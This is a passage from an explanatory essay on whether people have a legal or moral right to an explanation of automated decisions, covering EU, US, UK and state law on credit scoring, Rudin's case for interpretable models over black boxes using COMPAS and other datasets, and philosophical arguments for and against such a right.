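| Article 15 entitles people only to a general account of the system. | Wrong. It also covers how the company reached a specific result. |
| Article 22(3) does not itself list a right to explanation. | Still true. The CJEU found the right in Article 15. |
| Recital 71 is not binding. | Still true, but the CJEU used it to interpret Article 15. |
| Companies need not disclose their full algorithm. | Still true, and disclosing it would not be enough. |
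| The rules cover only solely automated decisions. | Still true, but a score can be such a decision. |
| Trade secrets can limit what people learn. | Still true, but an authority or court decides how far. |

The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the right to contest and did not mention the drafting history, on which the paper had relied heavily. Wachter and colleagues were wrong about how the court would read the law, though the result is close to the law they wanted.

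### The AI Act's own right to explanation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a separate right to explanation in Article 86. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces its main conditions. To have this right, a person must be subject to a decision that someone based on output from a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

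Annex III of the EU's AI Act includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, along with many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 86 does not cover the annex's systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help run electricity grids. For the others, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

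The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act over the GDPR is that it isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A person can therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer considered the score carefully and then made up her own mind. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly fills gaps that the CJEU's judgments have left.

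It is hard to determine whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. Shortly before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of its rules. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

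A lender nevertheless has two good arguments for not answering. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply until December 2027, so the lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design later changes significantly. If that date is December 2027, the exemption covers every credit model in use today.

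A court could reject both arguments. It might hold that a system's presence in Annex III is enough, and that a delay meant to give developers time to meet technical standards should not deprive people of explanations. The text favours the lender, though, and B would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Even then, Article 86 might not require her lender to explain anything as long as the lender kept its old model. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change in its design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

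### What happened to Article 22?

A second proposal, the broader Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. The European Commission wanted to make clear that a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the changes to Article 22's structure.

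On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their joint position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording as of December 2026.

A change to Article 22 could also affect the right to explanation. The CJEU found that right in Article 15, but Article 15 uses Article 22's definition of an automated decision. If the EU narrowed that definition, fewer people could demand an explanation.

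### America's principal reasons

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has a much older rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days.

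The reasons a lender gives for its decision must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The same rules apply whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B advises against giving more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the time was too short or too long.

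The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who barely qualified. Another is to use the average for all applicants instead. Both methods depend on each factor having its own score. A lender using a neural network has to construct these scores, and Wells Fargo's researchers proposed using Shapley credits to do so. Choosing a baseline, already a difficulty, then also becomes a question of legal compliance.

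In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that they may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also noted that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the closest reason on the government's sample form if it isn't the real one.

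The bureau has since retreated from much of its older guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025, so lenders may have less reason to expect it to enforce its strict reading. But the circulars only interpreted the law. Regulation B still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to understand, and applicants can sue lenders that violate the Act.

### Britain and the American states

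Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law before they automate a significant decision, unless they use sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

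In return, companies must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not specify that the information must include reasons. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved, because Britain kept that part of the GDPR. However, British courts may choose whether to follow the CJEU's 2025 interpretation of it.

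On paper, Minnesota's privacy law, in force since 31 July 2025, goes further than British law. When a company has used profiling to make a significant decision about consumers, they can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, they can also learn what they could have done, or could do in future, to get a different result. If the company's data were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. These rights combine most of what Wachter and colleagues wanted from counterfactuals with the recourse that Ustun and colleagues studied. However, the law exempts banks, credit unions and financial data covered by federal privacy law, so it rarely applies to loans.

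California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules that will let people ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### The same refusal under each law

Suppose the toy lender refuses Applicant B after seven years in her job, without any human involvement. What it would have to tell her depends on where she lives:

| Law | Does B have to ask? | What the lender would tell her |
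|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Yes | It used her income, debt and time in the job. It could add how far other values would have changed the result. |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Yes | Probably nothing before December 2027. After that, the model's role and the main elements of the refusal, if the GDPR does not already cover them. |
| Regulation B (US) | Sometimes | Its principal reasons, such as too much debt for her income. |
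| UK data protection law | For the logic, yes | An automated system refused her, and she can contest this. On request, it would describe the logic. |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Yes | Nothing, if the lender is a bank. |

The American notice has a practical advantage because B doesn't need to suspect that an algorithm was used before she learns anything. At worst, she has to reply to a letter that tells her she can ask for reasons. Under the GDPR, she has to know about her right and use it. CK did both and was still in court more than five years after winning a final ruling.

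The American notice is weaker on content. The reasons it lists depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. If the lender compared B with her own position five years earlier, the notice could list only "length of employment". She would naturally take this to mean that seven years was too short. She would get the loan with two more years of employment, but also with three fewer, and the lender would not have to mention the second possibility.

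The GDPR gives her a better chance of finding out. The lender has to let her see which data it used, so it could not mention only her debt. If it explained how changes to each of the three figures would have affected the result, she would learn that it would have approved her with either fewer or more years in the job. She could then ask a human reviewer why the model treats people in between differently. But a lender could name all three figures, give a counterfactual for her debt alone and claim to have followed the judges' suggestion. Until a court rules on such a letter, nobody can be sure that it is insufficient.

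None of these laws requires the lender to justify counting steady employment against her. In Europe and Britain she can contest the decision, and a reviewer with real authority might overturn it. But the lender could also consider her objection and refuse her again.

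## Should models that people can read replace black boxes?

The law generally lets a lender use a black-box model if the lender can explain the results. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, organisations should instead use a model that people can read.

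The first of her two main arguments is that a post hoc explanation, by which she means a second model that imitates the black box, must be wrong somewhere. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, but an explanation can also avoid error by covering fewer cases. "If you had owed £3,000 less, we would have approved your loan" is exactly true of Applicant B, yet it could not replace the toy lender because it gives no decision for anyone else.

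Rudin's second argument is that people accept black boxes because they wrongly assume that readable models are less accurate. She says there is often no significant difference when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. She once helped predict electrical failures in New York from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But being able to read a model helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which it told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

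### Two readable models

Many American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained a model for the same task that fits in four lines:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
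3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a woman of 22 with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. She can see that it would not have done so if she had one prior offence or were 24. She can also object, for example, that no rule applies to a woman of 19 with three prior offences, but the prediction changes when that woman turns 21, although younger people generally reoffend more.

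CORELS, the program that found this list, looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.005, a rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates the lowest score that any completion of an unfinished list could achieve, and discards the unfinished list if a finished one already has a lower score. When no unfinished lists remain, CORELS has proved that no list built from the same conditions has a lower score on the training data.

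The other model is a points score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, give one for defendants in Broward County, Florida. A defendant gets one point for each of these:

- being 31 or younger
- having at least four prior misdemeanor charges
- having been charged with anything in the last three years

The estimated risk of reoffending within two years is 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)), which is 12%, 27%, 50% or 73% for zero, one, two or three points. A 30-year-old man whose only earlier charge was a misdemeanor two years ago has two points and an estimated risk of 50%, while a 32-year-old man with the same record has one point and an estimated risk of 27%.

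Doctors have long used scores like this. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke from five conditions, and a panel of experts chose its points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes a method that learns the points from data instead. The method searches for whole numbers that fit the data well and penalises each item it includes in the score.

A judge who reads the Broward score can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know that. Scores with fewer inputs also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

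### How good is COMPAS?

Journalists at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of defendants in Broward County and published them in 2016. Angelino and colleagues used these data to compare COMPAS with their rule lists, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest:

| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 137 | age, sex and prior offences |
| Formula | secret | three rules and a default |
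| Average accuracy | 66.0% | 66.5% |

The second accuracy figure is an average over ten lists, each trained on a different part of the data and all similar to the one above. The half-point difference is well within the variation between tests.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year dataset left out people followed for less than two years only if they had *not* reoffended, so it included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the accuracy of COMPAS. On the corrected data, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 63.8% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS. The rule list's tie with COMPAS is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but because COMPAS is a weak predictor, the tie is poor evidence that readable models can match a strong one.

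The better-known dispute is about race. ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants, partly because a linear model it had fitted to the scores gave weight to race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this and relied on a different measure of fairness. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that the scores seem to fall with age along a curve, so a linear model could show an effect of race that was really due to age. But the COMPAS formula is secret, so they had to approximate it, as ProPublica had. They lacked many of the questionnaire answers and admit that they can't verify their reconstruction.

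Anyone can see that the rule list doesn't use race, without having to reconstruct it. Yet it wrongly predicts arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). A readable model lets people see that the question is whether courts should count past arrests, which may themselves reflect biased policing, but it doesn't settle that question.

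### What does readability cost?

Wang and colleagues also tested stronger models on the Broward data and on a much larger dataset from Kentucky. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. XGBoost, the black box here, combines many decision trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs.

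| Two-year reoffending | Points score | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward (1,956 records) | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.655 |
| Kentucky (about 250,000 records) | 0.708 | 0.751 | 0.759 |

COMPAS scored 0.631 in Broward. Wang and colleagues conclude that readable models can perform as well as black boxes, and one of them, the boosting machine, nearly does. But a scoring system simple enough for a judge to memorise scores 0.05 lower than XGBoost in Kentucky, so whether readability reduces performance depends on how readable the model has to be.

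On a wider range of data, the simplest models do badly. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, rates methods the way chess players are rated, by how often they beat each other. The best method, a neural network, was rated 1,569, and the best linear model was rated 919. Switching from that linear model to the best method for each dataset would also cut the error by about 31% on average. Black boxes have improved since. In one comparison in *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear model is rated 949, against 1,174 for a pretrained network called TabPFN-2.6. In another, with 99 methods, TabPFN-2.6 is 380 points behind the leader.

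Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers linear models too simple to be a fair test. A linear model must change its prediction by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. She recommends additive models, which give each input its own curve, and decision trees optimised as a whole.

Such models close much of the accuracy gap with black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On one dataset, XGBoost, a black box, scored 0.942 and logistic regression, a linear method, scored 0.476, but an ordinary decision tree reached 0.844. On another, all three scored between 0.78 and 0.82. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests an additive model, the kind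 that Rudin prefers. Its AUC was 0.900, against 0.917 for the black box, which the paper describes as a real loss of accuracy. The black box would correctly order about 17 more of every thousand pairs of a positive and a negative case.

The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion to Rudin's. It turned post hoc explanations of the black box into predictors and found that they did almost as well as the black box. It therefore recommends keeping the black box and explaining it. That may suit a researcher who wants to know the general trends in a model, but it is less helpful to someone like Applicant B, whose result went against the trend.

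The gap probably varies a lot from problem to problem. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on small tables. It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results don't show how large the gap is. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, they found no stable ranking of the methods and couldn't tell from a dataset's characteristics which would do best. A lender therefore can't conclude that it needs a black box after trying only one readable model, because another might predict better.

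### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin explains the small gaps by what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Very different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of a *Rashomon set*:

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 34% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 35% of the time.

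Rudin argues that noise makes the set of models with similar errors large. If two loan applicants have identical records, but one repays while the other loses her job and defaults, no model can predict both outcomes correctly. A complicated model can fit such accidents in its training data, but they don't repeat among new applicants, so the added complexity gains little and many different models end up with similar errors. If the set is large enough, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, some models in the set will be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of this under stated assumptions.

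*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy way to check whether a simple model is likely to do as well as a complex one, which is to run several very different algorithms on the data. If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. On the COMPAS data, Angelino and colleagues found no significant differences between their rule lists and eight other algorithms. There is much less reason to expect a simple model to match XGBoost on the dataset where XGBoost scored 0.942 and logistic regression scored 0.476.

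Rudin sees the variety of equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can pick the most readable one without losing accuracy. But models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals. One might approve an applicant's loan while another rejects it, and the lender could just as easily pick the most profitable model. If the lender can't justify its choice by accuracy, it needs another reason to give the applicants who are rejected because of that choice.

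### Where the remedy runs out

The argument from noise doesn't apply to most images, speech or text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to erase a complicated model's advantage, and Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate these fields. She still thinks they can be made partly readable. Her group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it came from. But the network also learned what counts as similar, so a user can see which two heads it matched but not why it scored them as similar. On language models, Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose a readable model, and that many no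 longer can.

A readable model also needs readable inputs. A lender could approve only applicants whose credit agency score is above 90. That rule is simple, but rejected applicants, like the people SCHUFA scored, would not be told how their score was calculated.

Lipton's warning that a large linear model can be harder to follow than a small network also applies to additive models. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots of popular "glass-box" models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. One of these models is the explainable boosting machine that performed about as well as XGBoost, so some of the evidence that readable models can match black boxes comes from models that are often hard to interpret. Koike replaces the irregular shapes with smooth bumps, and on six datasets the result was about as accurate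 as a standard additive model but slightly less accurate than models that include pairs of inputs.

A simple model can still be kept secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be simple enough to understand if its owner published it, and that it is a black box only because the formula is a trade secret. A short formula is also easier for competitors to copy, which gives companies a reason to make their models more complicated than necessary.

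### Replace the model or change the explanation?

Rudin cites the 2019 paper by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, and agrees with them that an approximation of a model is not itself an explanation. She would call approximations "summaries of predictions", and Mittelstadt describes them as tools from which people can derive explanations. But Mittelstadt's group wants a better explanation of whatever model the lender uses, while Rudin wants the lender to use a model that people can read.

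She doubts that counterfactuals are enough for important decisions. Like Barocas and colleagues, she points out that a lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant. Counterfactuals also don't help anyone weigh facts outside the database. If a loan officer knows that B is about to be promoted, "£3,000 less debt" doesn't help him judge how much the promotion should count, while a points score would at least show him how many points similar facts get.

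For B, a readable model would have a more basic advantage. In an additive model without terms for pairs of inputs, going from two years in a job to seven changes every applicant's total by the same amount, so it can't help A and hurt B. The lender could still penalise people with five to eight years in a job, but anyone could see the dip in the curve, and the lender couldn't hide it by writing to B only about her debt. The additive model would miss the toy network's pattern in who repays, which would cause some loss of accuracy if the pattern was real, but none if it was an accident of the training data.

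But seeing the model isn't always enough. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistake about bathrooms. B would probably still want a contrastive explanation, in which someone points out the part of the curve that lost her the loan. A lender with a readable model can give her one without approximating the model, and she can check it. Readable models and counterfactuals therefore work well together, and counterfactuals matter most where no readable model is accurate enough or the owner refuses to publish the model.

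Rudin proposes two rules to make companies choose readable models. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The ban would lead to arguments over what counts as equal performance and what counts as readable. The reporting rule avoids most of these arguments. It would also show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using a readable model on its own applicants, which general benchmarks can't show. The reports would need an outside check, because a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to try hard to build an accurate readable model.

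## Is an explanation owed when a system can be shown to work?

An organisation may have good evidence that its black box works even where no readable model is accurate enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine such evidence matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises moods. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

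He doesn't want hospitals to trust every model with a good test score. He thinks regulators should limit each model to specific tasks, and that before hospitals use a model, a trial should compare it with current care and measure what happens to patients.

A model that works for one task can be dangerous when used for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. But using the network to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which was all its data could support, and that nobody should have used it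 for anything else.

That is true, but someone first has to notice that the two questions differ. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the difference, since the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial might have exposed the problem by harming some of them, whereas reading a model exposes it without putting anyone at risk.

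### From accuracy to health

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) accept that the comparison with aspirin defeats the case for a total ban on black boxes. They still think doctors can have good reason to prefer an interpretable model, because accurate findings help patients only if doctors act on them.

Suppose 100 patients have a treatable eye disease. A black box detects 95 of them and a readable model detects 90. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's findings and 95% of the readable model's, they will treat 76 patients with the black box and about 86 with the readable model. The black box leads to more patients being treated only if doctors act on more than 90% of its findings.

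These figures are invented, and the experiment with apartment prices is evidence against them. Seeing a model's coefficients didn't make people follow its predictions more closely. Hatherley and colleagues have better evidence that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. They cite interviews in which some doctors said they wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas of an image. The doctors would then judge these areas themselves, so the system didn't have to be very accurate.

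London's own standard could settle much of this dispute. A trial that measured patients' health would reflect the findings that doctors ignored, and might favour the readable model.

### Are people any easier to understand?

In a 2016 survey, Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues contrasted algorithms with human decision-makers, who can in principle give their reasons when asked. John Zerilli and colleagues replied in 2019 that this sets a double standard. A loan officer may decide within seconds, partly because an applicant is well dressed. If the applicant asks why, the officer will give reasons, but people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

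Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation. They object to demands for a model's inner workings, because nobody asks to see what happened in a loan officer's brain. They think a machine's explanation should resemble the ones people give each other, which usually name the few considerations that mattered most. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already taken a step toward this with counterfactual explanations, which don't disclose a model's inner workings.

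But questioning a person is useful even if he doesn't know his own motives. If the officer tells Applicant B that he refused her because of her debt, she can point out that he approved a colleague who owes more. He then has to defend the difference or reconsider. His stated reason may not have caused the decision, but he has committed himself to it. A lender could commit itself to reasons for its model's decisions in the same way, but sending B a SHAP value of −0.22 for debt doesn't do that.

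It may also be fair to ask more of a machine than of a person. A lender can easily test its model on a thousand versions of one application, which nobody can do with the same loan officer. The toy lender's odd treatment of time in the job also affects everyone with finances like B's, whereas an officer's odd habits affect only the applicants he sees.

### Which decisions need an explanation?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. People don't have to explain every decision, and a model's weather forecasts need no explanation either. Refusing someone a loan requires one, so Robbins would not let an opaque model make that decision.

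The "catch" in his title is that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. He argues that anyone with a list of these could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This doesn't follow, because the list doesn't specify how much each consideration should count. A parole board may agree to consider a prisoner's age and previous offences without knowing how strongly either predicts reoffending. Researchers can learn that from data and still produce a model that people can read, as they did with the points score for Broward County. Robbins's argument is therefore a reason to avoid opaque models for such decisions, but not to avoid machine learning.

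*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) also focuses on the decision but is more permissive. It argues that people can explain a high-risk decision even if an opaque system helped them make it, unless the system has largely replaced them and left them to check its outputs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

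A diagnosis can meet this condition. Suppose a black box flags a shadow on a patient's lung scan, and her doctor orders a biopsy that finds cancer. He can explain the diagnosis by pointing to the biopsy, and she doesn't need to know why the model flagged the shadow. She depends more on the model if it finds nothing, because her doctor may then not order a biopsy. But the hospital can estimate how often the model misses cancer by checking how many patients whose scans it didn't flag are later found to have the disease.

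The condition is much harder to meet for a parole decision. Suppose a board keeps a man in prison because a black box rates him likely to reoffend. No test comparable to a biopsy can confirm the rating, and because he stays in prison, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended. The model may have a good record among the prisoners the board released and still be wrong about the kind of prisoner the board keeps in.

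Some American states have used COMPAS in parole decisions, but research cited by Walmsley (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* found it no more accurate than people without training. Even if London's argument justifies using a model in the lung scan case, it can't justify using one that is no more accurate than untrained people.

The prisoner may also want to know things he can't learn from an accuracy figure, such as what he could do before his next hearing to improve his chances, or whether the model counts arrests that never led to a conviction. The patient has less need to ask such questions, because cancer doesn't depend on a rule that she could have learned to satisfy or could call unfair.

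### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on questions like the prisoner's. She argues that people have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy* when they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Informed self-advocacy means being able to influence the rules that govern them, act in ways that satisfy those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest doesn't depend on whether the institution uses computers, and her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning what he is accused of.

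She argues that an interest supports a right only if it faces a serious threat, no other measure protects it as well, and the burden of protecting it is tolerable. One could object that evidence of unfairness would protect people just as well as an explanation. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and to see that something was wrong, they would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant.

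The explanation Vredenburgh has in mind therefore includes the rule, the main reasons for it, and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. Unlike a counterfactual, which identifies a change that would reverse the model's decision, this explanation would tell a loan applicant what helps people repay their debts. Employers who gave this kind of advice would not tell job applicants to raise their GitHub activity with trivial updates.

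A description of the rule a system follows is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was rightly claiming benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

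That worked because the rule was simple. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that imitate them, the approximations that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticised in 2019. She considers such explanations easy to produce. A simplified account of the toy lender might well lead B to believe that longer employment helps. Vredenburgh accepts that some simple accounts will be inaccurate. Where they are, her right would forbid a black box if the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or denies an entitlement, and people have no chance to understand how to satisfy the rules. That would exclude the parole model. She would accept rougher explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs.

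Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right would in most cases be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than another way of giving people what they need. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on science. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

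The rarity of such cases is a weak objection, because people can't know in advance whether theirs is one of them. Everyone convicted of a crime can benefit from a right of appeal, even if courts overturn few convictions.

A better objection is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, point out that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can have it checked independently. They argue that insisting on such explanations reduces accuracy when the right criteria have to be discovered and can't be set in advance, whether people or machines make the decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. Legality, fairness and trust can still justify a detailed explanation in some cases. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic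 Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) had also based its case on trust. The accuracy argument suits the lung scan, since doctors are still discovering what early cancer looks like, better than it suits parole, where legislators can decide in advance which facts may count against a prisoner.

### When is an explanation worth its cost?

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, start from the fact that explanations take time. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced ones don't, because they make fewer mistakes and would see fewer patients. From examples like this they derive three conditions under which society expects an explanation:

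- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- It would be useful to know about a mistake, for instance because the victim could get compensation.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as unreliable data, a strange result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law" treats the seriousness of the harm and the strength of the evidence of a mistake as matters of degree, so serious harm can justify demanding an explanation even when the evidence is weak. The paper recommends holding AI systems to roughly the same standard of explanation as people for now, though a different standard may be appropriate later.

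B easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is a problem. If she knows only that the lender refused her, she has no particular reason to suspect a mistake, because the opacity hides both the mistake and the evidence for it. To suspect one, she would have to learn that the lender approved two colleagues with the same income and debt. American discrimination law partly solves this by accepting statistics. If an employer's hiring procedure excludes far more women than men, for example, the employer can be required to justify it, even if no rejected woman can show what happened in her own case.

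### Evidence that the system is reliable

If the lender doesn't have to explain its decisions, it needs another way to show that they are sound. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in believing a black box's results if the process that produces them is reliable. They apply *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Evidence of reliability can include tests against known cases, checks that the results hold up when conditions change, experts' knowledge and the system's past record.

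This gives the patient good odds of a correct finding, which may be what she wants most. But if 95% of a model's findings are correct, she still doesn't know whether hers is among the other 5%. A reliable finding also doesn't settle whether a treatment is worth its side effects to her. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may still not be justified in acting on it.

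Evidence of reliability helps the prisoner less, because the parole board learns whether a prediction was right only for the prisoners it releases. Even a perfectly reliable prediction would not show that the state is justified in keeping him in prison for what he is likely to do.

### Justification instead of explanation

Wachter and Mittelstadt made a proposal of their own in 2019, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that European data protection law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it, such as that someone is a bad credit risk. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade people's privacy or damage their reputation and are hard to verify, yet feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to show three things:

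- The data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
- The inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose.
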